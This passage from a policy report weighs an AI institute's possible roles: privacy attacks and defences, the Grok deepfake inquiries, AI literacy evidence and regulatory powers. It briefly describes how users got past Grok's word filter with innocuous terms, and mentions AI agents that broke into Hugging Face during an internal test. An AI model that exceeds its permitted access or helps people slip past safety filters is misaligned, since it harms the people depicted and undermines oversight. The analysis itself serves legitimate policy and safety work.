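As with rare harms in chat logs, a larger share of the flags is wrong when patients are rare. In a group of 100,000 people that included 1,000 patients, the narrow method would flag 20 patients and 99 others, so only 17 per cent of its flags would be right. An attacker who already suspects that someone is a patient is therefore more dangerous than one who searches a whole town.

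These attacks have so far worked much better on some models than on others. Duan and colleagues tried several on large language models in 2024, and most did barely better than random guessing, partly because the models were trained on so much text and on most of it only a few times. The attacks are much more likely to work on a model that a company has fine-tuned repeatedly on the same few thousand messages. An institute with limited time should probably test fine-tuned models in health and finance before the general models they are built on.

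### Differential privacy and its limits

Testing can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the randomized training procedure. D is a dataset that contains a particular patient's record, and D′ is the same dataset without it. S is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that would lead an attacker to flag this patient. The chance of such a result with the record must be at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus a small allowance, δ. The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

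For membership inference, the formula means that the true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. Suppose the company had trained its model with ε = 1 and a negligible δ. Since e is about 2.7, an attacker who flags 0.1 per cent of other people could flag at most 0.27 per cent of the patients on average, or about 14 instead of 100. With ε = 8 the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the formula doesn't rule out the attacker flagging every patient. Users therefore can't judge how much protection differential privacy gives them unless the company states its ε.

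Developers usually train a model this way by capping the effect of each example on each update and then adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Google released VaultGemma, a small language model, in September 2025. It had trained the whole model with ε of at most 2, and its tests detected no memorised text. But Google said the model was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. That is a large loss for a general chatbot, though perhaps an acceptable one for a model that only sorts patients' messages.

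The guarantee also leaves a good deal uncovered:

- It does not stop a model from learning general facts and applying them to individuals. If the model learns from thousands of patients that a certain pair of drugs usually means HIV, it can guess the diagnosis of anybody who takes them.
- It protects a unit that the developer chooses. VaultGemma's unit is a passage of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a phone number that appears in 500 passages gets much weaker protection.
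- It covers training only. A photograph that a user uploads afterwards, or a list of medicines that an app looks up, is outside it.
- It can make bias worse. The noise that hides individuals also hides patterns in small groups, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that accuracy fell most for groups with little data.

Nor does it give a company the right to use the data in the first place.

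### How well other remedies work

Documenting datasets is the cheapest remedy. Before training, the developer records where the data came from, on what terms and whom it represents. These records are often poor. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70 per cent of the time, with errors in more than half of cases. Good records don't protect anyone by themselves, but without them an authority can't tell whose data a company used, and a hospital can't tell that a model's training data included hardly any patients like its own.

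Developers can also filter data before training. Software is good at spotting text with a fixed format, such as card numbers and email addresses, but much worse at recognising that "the head teacher at my son's school, the one with the limp" identifies somebody. Crude filters can also cause other harms. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that a list of banned words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities from a large web dataset. Using that filter to make a model less offensive might also make it serve those groups worse.

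Deleting a record from the dataset after training does not change the model. The developer can retrain from scratch without the record, but this is far too expensive to do each time someone asks. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the record.

It is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed information or only hidden it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues took models that had supposedly unlearned some text and compressed them by storing their numbers less precisely, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware. For one class of unlearning methods, the models showed an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83 per cent after. An authority that accepts unlearning as compliance should therefore also ask for tests on compressed and fine-tuned copies, particularly if the developer publishes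 the model for download.

Output blocking is quicker. The developer leaves the model unchanged and adds filters that reject certain requests or answers. Companies can add these filters within days and improve them as people find ways around them. The filters don't help once someone has downloaded the model and removed them, and they don't address unlawful data collection. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, relied mainly on output blocking in the largest data-harm case of 2026.

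### What data authorities already do

Data-protection authorities have dealt with AI for years, often before products reach the public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for the whole EU for many technology companies, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how, between 2021 and 2025, companies voluntarily showed the regulator AI products before launch so that it could identify risks and influence the design.

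Ireland's Data Protection Commission can also go to court. In August 2024 it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court about the social network X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. According to the commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The commission later opened an inquiry into whether the training had been lawful, and Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data* notes that it could fine X up to 4 per cent of its global revenue.

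When the court case ended, the Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities agree on common positions, how far AI models process personal data at each stage and what lawful basis developers could have. The board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. It makes three main points:

- A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use.
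- Developers may be able to rely on legitimate interest. They must name the interest, show that they need the personal data to pursue it, and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned, including what those people would reasonably expect.
- Unlawful training can affect whether anyone may later use the model. Authorities can order remedies as severe as erasing the dataset or the model itself. If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to its use.

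Much therefore depends on whether a model is anonymous, but the board gives no number for how unlikely extraction must be. It does list attacks that developers should test against, including membership inference and training data extraction, so in effect only a laboratory can carry out this legal test.

Their record on enforcement is mixed. The ICO (2026) says its talks with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta improved transparency and security in their AI products. By October, ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes to how they handle British users' data. But the Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies have paid barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine first. An objection before launch may matter more to a company in a hurry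 to release a product than a fine several years later.

### The Grok inquiries

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Users soon asked Grok to undress women and children in them. The Canadian ruling cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January 2026, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that the images existed, which the companies did not deny, but he did not endorse a figure.

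xAI already had safeguards. It filtered requests for certain words and compared images against lists of known child abuse material. But a list of known images is of little use against a picture that a model has just made, and users got round the word filter with harmless-looking terms such as "paint" and "floss". The companies became aware of the problem on 28 December. They took until 8 January to block such images from Grok's public account on X, and another six days to do so on the private versions.

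xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks beforehand, and had rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk. It had made no separate assessment of the public account, on the grounds that the account processed no new data. Dufresne disagreed, because the account posted its pictures where anyone in the thread could see them. The same gap appears in Europe. X has to assess its risks every year under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

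Dufresne opened the Canadian case on 15 January and published his findings on 11 June. The legal question did not require laboratory testing. The companies admitted they had no process for getting consent from the people in the pictures, but argued that users were responsible. Dufresne answered that the companies were responsible because they had built the tool, hosted it and made money from it.

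He found it much harder to tell whether the problem had stopped. His office relied on the companies' written statements and on public sources. X said that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the starting total. If that total was 3 million, 1.5 million would remain. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, but that number depends more on how many people complain than on how many images exist. xAI provided no figures on how well its measures worked in the standalone app.

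The best independent evidence came from another non-profit group, AI Forensics, which analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal clothing. In its samples from 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10 per cent. This suggests that the blocks had a considerable effect, but minimal clothing is an imperfect measure of sexualised deepfakes, and outsiders can't sample what people make in private.

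An institute could have tested the safeguards directly. Its staff might use photographs of consenting adults, send Grok 3,000 requests in varied wording, and count the sexualised images that came back. If there were none, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. At 100,000 such requests a day, up to 100 could still succeed. The result would hold only for the kinds of wording tested, so the testers would have to repeat the test as users invented new ones. They would also need to send ordinary requests, because a filter that refused to edit any photo would otherwise get a perfect score. Making sexual images of children is illegal in most countries, even for a test, unless the law provides an exception, so for those requests the testers could check only whether the system stops before it makes a picture.

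Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, would have lacked the power to act even on good test results. He recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, and the law does not let him compel them, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has used the case to ask for powers to fine companies and issue orders. The companies did agree to an annual independent audit and quarterly statistical reports. Dufresne recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved, and gave them six months, until mid-December 2026, to document their monitoring.

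Authorities elsewhere have stronger powers but have moved more slowly:

- The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in Ireland on 17 February. JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images* (2026) lists the duties at issue, among them having a lawful basis, designing products to protect data and assessing the risks beforehand.
- The European Commission began an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January. It was still undecided on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much if officials don't enforce the existing law.
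- In Britain, the ICO has opened formal investigations into X and xAI. Ofcom, the media regulator, has its own inquiry, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).
- The British MP Jess Asato did not wait for the regulators. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that Asato asked the court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards.

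Meanwhile, the Irish commission raised a new concern about X's AI agent, Grok Bot. In November, X confirmed that it had stopped training models on information the agent had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. The commission got this change by requesting it, without using a laboratory or imposing a fine.

### Three ways to divide the work

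An institute could make data harms a full part of its work. It has engineers, computing and early access to models, and it could test for leaks of personal data and unequal performance while testing for cyber skills. It could also cover harms that fall partly outside data law, such as a medicines app that works less well for women. But it would have no power to make anyone fix what it found, and it would spend much of its time on questions of consent and lawful basis, which data authorities understand far better. In Britain, ministers would also have to reverse their decision to remove bias from the institute's work.

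Leaving data harms alone would keep the institute's specialists on weapons, hacking and loss of control. The data authorities' record offers some support for this approach. They stopped companies from training on private messages and got ten developers to make changes, without any obvious help from an institute. They could also hire their own engineers. The main evidence against this approach is the Canadian case, in which Dufresne settled the legal questions within five months but could not close the case because nobody had independently measured whether the safeguards worked. If every authority built its own laboratory to answer such questions, they would compete with the institutes and the companies for the same few people.

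The third option is for the institute to act as technical adviser to the data authority. The authority would decide what it needed to know, such as whether personal data can be extracted from a model or whether a new filter works. The institute would design and run the tests, then report the results and how uncertain they were. The authority would decide what the law required. This seems the best of the three options because it supplies what was missing in the Grok case without asking the institute to make legal judgments. The same team could also advise equality bodies and sectoral regulators when a model performs worse for some groups than others, which a data authority may have no power to pursue.

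Companies could reasonably object, because they voluntarily let the institute test unreleased models and might stop if the results could be used in a case against them. The institute should keep safety testing separate from data investigations. For an investigation, the authority would obtain access under its own legal powers, and the institute's staff would use only that access. A commissioner with powers as weak as Canada's would need the company's agreement.

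Britain's AI Security Institute also has a conflict of interest. The ICO has asked the institute, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about recent tests and use of AI agents. The institute can't advise the ICO on an investigation into its own conduct, so the ICO would need at least a few engineers of its own, or a contract with a university, for such cases.

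## Informing the public and teaching AI literacy

A data authority can act on an institute's test results, but a patient using a medicines app will probably never hear of them. Informing the public can mean publishing test results, warning people about a particular product or risk, or teaching AI literacy.

Suppose an institute confirms that the app PillPal leaves out warnings about drug combinations. It could publish a report on the test. The medicines regulator could tell people on warfarin not to rely on the app's dose advice until the company fixes the app. A teacher could use the case to show a class that a chatbot may not know which medicines a user takes.

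| Task | What an institute would produce | For whom | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | A report on how a model did and how staff tested it, with a plain summary | Regulators, researchers, journalists, companies that build on the model | Institutes, private testers and developers |
| Warning | A short notice that names the product, the danger and what to do | People who use the product | Regulators for each field; cyber agencies for security flaws |
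| Teaching | Lessons, examples and training for teachers | Pupils, workers and the general public | Schools, employers, science agencies and training bodies |

Canada divides the work similarly. Under the national strategy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched in June, the Canadian AI Safety Institute is to conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models, while a separate initiative teaches AI literacy.

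### What an institute can publish

Benchmark scores are of little use to most people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85 per cent on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform. For PillPal, the institute might write that it asked the app 200 realistic questions about drug combinations and that 12 of the answers left out an important warning. It would also have to give the app's version and the date of the test, and explain that the test was not an official approval, because a company might well advertise it as one.

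Company secrets are one limit on what the institute can tell the public. Testers with early access may learn how a developer's filters work or what it plans to release next, and competitors could use that information. But the institute can usually report how often a filter failed without explaining how the filter works.

Dangerous details are harder to publish safely. If testers find a way to get weapons advice out of a model, they can publish the failure rate and the general type of attack, and give the attack's exact wording only to the developer. Once the developer has blocked the attack, they can publish more. With an open-weight model, they may have to keep the wording secret indefinitely.

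An institute's ability to inform the public may depend heavily on its access agreements with AI companies. An institute without a legal right to test a model has to accept the company's terms for access. If the agreement allows publication only with the company's consent, the company has a veto. If it instead gives the company ten days to point out errors and trade secrets, but leaves the final decision to the institute, it protects the same secrets without a veto. The agreement should also let the institute tell a regulator about an urgent danger that it can't yet make public.

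If companies could veto reports on their models, the published record would be misleading even if every report were accurate. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds serious weaknesses in four, and the companies block three of those reports. Readers then see seven reports, only one of which describes serious weaknesses, and may conclude that about 14 per cent of models have them when the true figure is 40 per cent. The institute could reduce this problem by listing every test it has completed, including those it can't describe.

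The UK institute has become more open about naming the models it tests. In May 2024, it published results for five models but identified them only by colours, so nobody could use the results to choose between products. Its December 2026 report on the Zero Energy cyber range names both OpenAI models.

### Whether warnings work

Warnings can change what people intend to do, at least when the warnings are specific. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* describes a randomised trial with 619 Australian adults who had no university education and had recently used ChatGPT. One group watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw images, and a third was a control group. The researchers then asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions.

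For riskier questions, which would normally need a clinician's judgement, the average intention to ask was 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in the control group. For low-risk questions the groups did not differ. This is a good result, because discouraging people from asking what "hypertension" means would do little for their safety. However, the trial measured intentions, and people in pain may still ask when they can't easily reach a clinician, such as at night.

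Just telling people to be suspicious seems to work less well. Peters and Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Encouraging distrust did not improve people's performance and tended to harm it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of people who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who had received no warning. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, so the warning may have made people more alert to errors without giving them a much better idea of how common errors were.

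A warning may also help people resist persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a general warning before they talked to a model that was trying to change their views. In one experiment, a further group learned about that model's particular motives. The researchers concluded that a light warning gives some protection. An election authority could issue one cheaply, though people who meet a persuasive chatbot outside an experiment may not have seen it.

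For PillPal, the medicines regulator should issue the warning, because patients and pharmacists already listen to it and it can follow up if the company does nothing. The institute should reproduce the fault, identify the affected versions and check the repair, so that the regulator knows when to withdraw the warning. If a general chatbot has the same fault and no obvious regulator, the institute might have to warn people itself. It would first need to give the company a short time to respond, since a mistaken warning could drive patients away from an app that was helping them.

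### Who has to teach AI literacy

The European Union places the duty to promote AI literacy on organisations that supply or use AI. The original Article 4 of the AI Act, which applied from February 2025, required them to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended article, in force since 27 July 2026, requires them to take measures to "support the development" of literacy. It also specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in its guidance, *AI literacy*.

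The European Commission had wanted to remove the duty on organisations and have only the Commission and national governments encourage literacy. Parliament insisted on keeping a duty to "support" it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the amendments. The remaining duty is light and does not require organisations to use a standard course, obtain a certificate or appoint an AI officer. Bundesnetzagentur still advises them to keep records, because a lack of literacy that leads to harm could count as a breach of the duty of care.

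Article 4 covers employees and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, but not its customers. PillPal's maker would have to train its own staff but would not have to teach its patients anything. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, Parliament's negotiating position also called for governments to support literacy in the wider population. The final article calls for government help only for the organisations that have the duty. The EU AI Office, the EU's closest equivalent to a safety institute, provides a list of literacy practices, a webinar and answers to common questions.

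In the United States, a House bill would authorise the National Science Foundation, which funds research and science education, to support AI literacy in schools. The support would cover teaching materials, teacher training and practical tools, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026). The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 1 in June 2026, but it is not yet law.

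At the same meeting, the House Science Committee approved bills that would have NIST, the US centre's parent agency, develop templates for documenting AI models and support research on detecting AI-generated content. NIST would therefore do the technical work, while an agency that already funds education would handle the teaching.

Canada's programme is further along. Its National AI Literacy Initiative offers free, self-paced online courses for students, teachers and the general public. The government has provided $13 million and is working with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research institute that also runs training, according to *Canadians can sign up for the government's free AI basics course* (Mountjoy, 2026). The students' course takes about three hours. HRD's *Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* gives the expected reach as up to a million students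 and more than 50,000 teachers. If the courses reach them all, the budget comes to about $12 a person, not counting anyone who takes the public course.

The courses are meant to help people judge AI-generated information, spot misinformation, bias and privacy problems, and use AI "more confidently and responsibly", according to BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative*. Experiments could test whether three hours of teaching can do that.

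### What the experiments found

There is little evidence that teaching AI literacy changes behaviour. The largest useful experiment is about fake images. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 American adults to one of five short lessons or to none. Each person then judged 15 images, ten of which were AI-generated.

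People who had no lesson recognised 61.3 per cent of the fake images. Written tips on what to look for, such as inconsistent lighting, raised this to 68.8 per cent, and adding example pictures raised it to 74.3 per cent without making people distrust real photographs. A game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how AI makes images had no significant effect. Courses that spend much of their time on how AI works may therefore do little to help people spot fakes.

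Two weeks later, Geissler and colleagues tested the participants again on new images and found no significant benefit from any of the lessons. The benefits of better training may last longer. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, a study of people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, cites another study in which the benefit of training ordinary people to spot AI-made faces lasted at least 20 days. But image generators keep improving, so people who learned to look for odd hands and shadows will need new tips.

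Teaching people when to reject a chatbot's advice has proved harder. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for four of them. About half the pupils had first read a short text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it.

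| | Read the full text (19 pupils) | Read a brief introduction (17 pupils) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% | −0.25, not significant |
| Rejected right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% | 0.78, significant |

Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual results, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Pupils who read the full text made the wrong choice about ChatGPT's advice on an average of 3.4 of the eight puzzles, counting both kinds of mistake, compared with 3.0 for the others. The text seems to have made its readers more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. They still felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely.

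Puppart and Aru studied so few pupils that they could easily have missed a real benefit. They would have needed about 250 pupils in each group to detect a fall in over-reliance of the size they saw.

A longer, more practical lesson did better in France. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. In the workshop, pupils practised checking whether a question to a chatbot contained enough information and whether the answer was good enough. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem, and half of these questions left out something important.

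Pupils from the workshop accepted the incomplete questions 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for the other pupils. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others (d = 0.80). Their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not at random, so the classes may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Still, the results suggest that pupils benefit more from practising a habit than from reading about a chatbot's faults. Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not predict how well they did. This is a reason for caution about studies that use self-ratings, such as *Train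 Yourself as an LLM* (2026), in which 141 people who played a model in training rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 others.

People can still be misled by errors in AI advice after substantial training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial can't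 show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

### Whether an institute should teach

One reason to give an institute some part in teaching is that its staff see new models early and know which failures are current, so they could replace outdated examples sooner than a textbook publisher. Another is that it doesn't sell AI, unlike some of the companies that now pay for training. Google's AI Opportunity Fund, for example, supported earlier student courses at Canada's training partner, according to Amii (2025), and Google has endorsed the American literacy bill. People may reasonably trust a public body more, provided it also publishes results that embarrass AI companies.

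Literacy could also help the institute's other work, such as incident reporting. A patient who knows that an app and the model inside it are separate products, and who saves a screenshot of the answer, can send a more useful report. This is plausible, but none of the teaching experiments above measured whether people report harm more often or more accurately.

An institute is badly equipped to teach large numbers of people, however. If 100 of the UK institute's specialists each gave a two-hour workshop to a different class of 30 every week for 40 weeks, they would reach 120,000 pupils, about an eighth of the number of students Canada hopes to reach with its online course. They would also lose a good part of each week's testing time, and many of them would probably be worse at teaching than an ordinary teacher.

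Teaching AI literacy also risks shifting blame to users. When Canada's privacy commissioner investigated Grok's sexualised images, the companies argued that users were responsible. PillPal's maker could similarly argue that a literate patient would have checked the dose with a pharmacist. But if doctors with 20 hours of training follow wrong advice, it is unreasonable to expect a patient with backache to catch it. The company can prevent the harm for every patient by fixing the app, and a literacy course should not excuse it from doing so.

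Governments also tend to fund literacy because they want people to use more AI. Canada's strategy aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians*. Britain has put skills and adoption into a single £200 million fund (Computer Weekly, *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*, 2026). Good training can improve both literacy and adoption, since people who understand a tool may use it more and better. The two aims conflict when people need to learn not to use a tool. Teaching patients to take dose questions to a pharmacist makes them safer but does not raise adoption, and an institute that was partly responsible for adoption would find it harder to publish bad news.

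Schools, employers and education agencies should therefore do the teaching. The institute could supply them with current examples and check their technical claims, but it could probably contribute most by finding out which lessons work. The experiments on relying on a chatbot's advice had 36 pupils and 44 doctors, whereas the UK institute's researchers have already helped run persuasion experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Working with an education department, the institute could randomly assign several hundred classes to different courses and test the pupils a term later. The test would include both right and wrong advice, so that a course couldn't succeed just by making pupils distrust everything.

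## Regulatory powers, over safety and beyond it

An institute that reproduces a fault or drafts a warning depends on somebody else to make the company act. The UK institute's founders chose this arrangement in 2023, when they ruled out regulation. Parliamentary committees, campaigners and members of the US Congress have since proposed stronger powers, but they disagree about how strong the powers should be and whether the institute should hold them.

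### From a request to a ban

Regulatory powers can be ranked by how much of the decision they take away from the developer. If an institute suspects that a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, what happens next depends on the powers available.

| Power | What happens to the suspect model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The institute asks to test it | Refuse, delay or limit the test |
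| Compulsory access and information | The developer must hand over the model and its own test results | Release the model whatever the tests show |
| Licensing of private auditors | An auditor with a state licence examines the developer's safety work and reports on it | Reject the auditor's advice, unless the law makes it binding |
| Conditions on release | The developer must add, say, a filter for virology questions before release | Meet the conditions or challenge them in court |
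| Blocking or withdrawal | An authority forbids the release or orders the model off the market | Appeal, or release it in another country |
| Fines | The developer pays if it breaks any of these duties | Pay and carry on, if the fine is small enough |

Fines come last in the table because they support all the compulsory powers. For example, a duty to hand over a model has little effect if a company can ignore it without being penalized.

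A government can give these powers to different bodies. The institute might have the right to demand the model, while a minister or regulator decides whether to block it. With an open-weight model, an authority has to act before the release, because a withdrawal order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### What voluntary access is worth

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the UK institute test their most advanced models before release. Six months later, three of the four leading developers had not given the institute the early access it wanted. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the Commons science committee also found the institute could not get access to some developers' models. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked the next government to name the companies responsible, according to Wired-Gov. The government can name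 companies without legislation, but this works only on companies that care about bad publicity.

According to Computer Weekly, the government of the time said in February 2024 that voluntary measures were likely to be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced AI, and that it would consider binding requirements.

The institute's access to models then improved without such powers. In a parliamentary debate reported by Westminster Brief in May 2026, a minister praised the institute as one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

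Four months later, the US government interrupted this access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, offering it only to a group of American organisations. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

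The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access. The two news reports were 17 days apart, and a model can go from first test to public release in less time.

A British law would have helped more in 2024 than in 2026. The companies had fallen short of their own promises in 2024, and a duty backed by fines might have changed their behaviour, but in 2026 they were responding to their own government. The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested that Britain make access a condition of operating in its market, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain. Parliament could instead impose the duty on any company that sells other models there. Anthropic might then have faced a British order to share the model and an American order not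 to, and it would probably have obeyed the American order because the US government could stop it from trading at home.

Still, the White House's request was informal, and a developer with a legal duty to the UK institute has a better reason to refuse such a request than one that has only made a promise. Voluntary access seems to work well most of the time, but it seems least reliable for the most sensitive models, which an institute most needs to test.

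### The case for compulsory access and blocking

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued for legal powers by comparing AI with medicines. Drug companies may help design the standards for clinical trials, but a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. Its researchers likened the British arrangement for AI to one in which drug companies set all the testing standards and nobody could refuse approval. They concluded that a testing regime is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

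Ada wanted the institute and sectoral regulators to be able to compel access to models, training data and documentation. Companies would also have to disclose how they made their models, including working conditions and estimated energy and water use. The institute and the regulators could then block a release that looked too unsafe, or remove a product already on the market. One of Ada's examples was voice cloning, which criminals were already using for fraud.

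This proposal is in some tension with Ada's other main claim, that evaluations can't establish whether a model is safe. If that is right, a regulator that relies on evaluations to approve models will often be wrong. Ada's researchers replied that the powers would improve the tests. Companies, which care most about performance and their reputations, currently have a strong influence on what testers measure. A regulator that could refuse approval could insist on tests that serve the public. This is plausible in the long run, but the regulator would have to start with the existing tests.

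Suppose a regulator tests 200 new models, 20 of them dangerous. The tests catch 14 of the 20 but wrongly flag 9 of the 180 harmless ones. The regulator therefore blocks 23 models, 39 per cent of them harmless, and misses 6 dangerous ones. If the law requires official approval before release, the makers of those six can tell customers that the government has cleared their products. If the law only allows the regulator to block a model when it finds evidence of danger, the six still go on sale, but their makers can't claim government approval.

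A power to block a model on evidence of danger is therefore easier to justify with today's tests than a requirement for approval. But the authority has to prove the danger, so a model whose danger nobody has learned to test for will go on sale. Ada returned to this problem in August 2025, when it proposed five tests for a British AI bill. One was how the government could know whether a system was safe to deploy, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

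ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants the state to intervene much earlier. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), it proposed that a national regulator issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model above a certain threshold, and another to put an approved model to substantially new uses or extend its abilities. Operators of large data centres would need the third kind for their computing. ControlAI also wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence, along with AI systems that can break out of their environment or improve other AI systems.

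The strongest reason to license training is that some dangers arise before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during a test inside OpenAI, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. But a regulator that licenses a training run has no model to examine, so it has to judge from the size of the run, the developer's forecast of what the model will do, and the precautions around it. If the forecast is wrong, the regulator may forbid a harmless model or permit a dangerous one. ControlAI's supporters accept that more harmless models will be forbidden because they think permitting one dangerous model could cause an irreversible catastrophe. People who consider such a catastrophe unlikely will find this policy too restrictive, and better testing will not settle that disagreement.

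British MPs have recently moved towards compelling AI developers to cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in the country's rules on AI safety. Among other gaps, it found that the country has no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, no controls on training and internal use, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In the virus example, an institute with only voluntary access would have to give way to the company if they disagreed.

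The MPs praised the UK institute but stressed that it is not a regulator. They wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Under this principle, the institute could report how much a model helps an amateur virologist, and a minister would decide whether that was too much.

### The case against giving them to the institute

Opponents of giving an institute regulatory powers argue that companies would then tell it less. A law can require a developer to hand over a model, but it can't easily make an engineer mention which weakness worries the team most. Testers also benefit from versions that customers will never see, such as the models without cyber safeguards that the UK institute used on its hardest hacking range. A developer might be slower to offer such a version if the results could lead to a ban.

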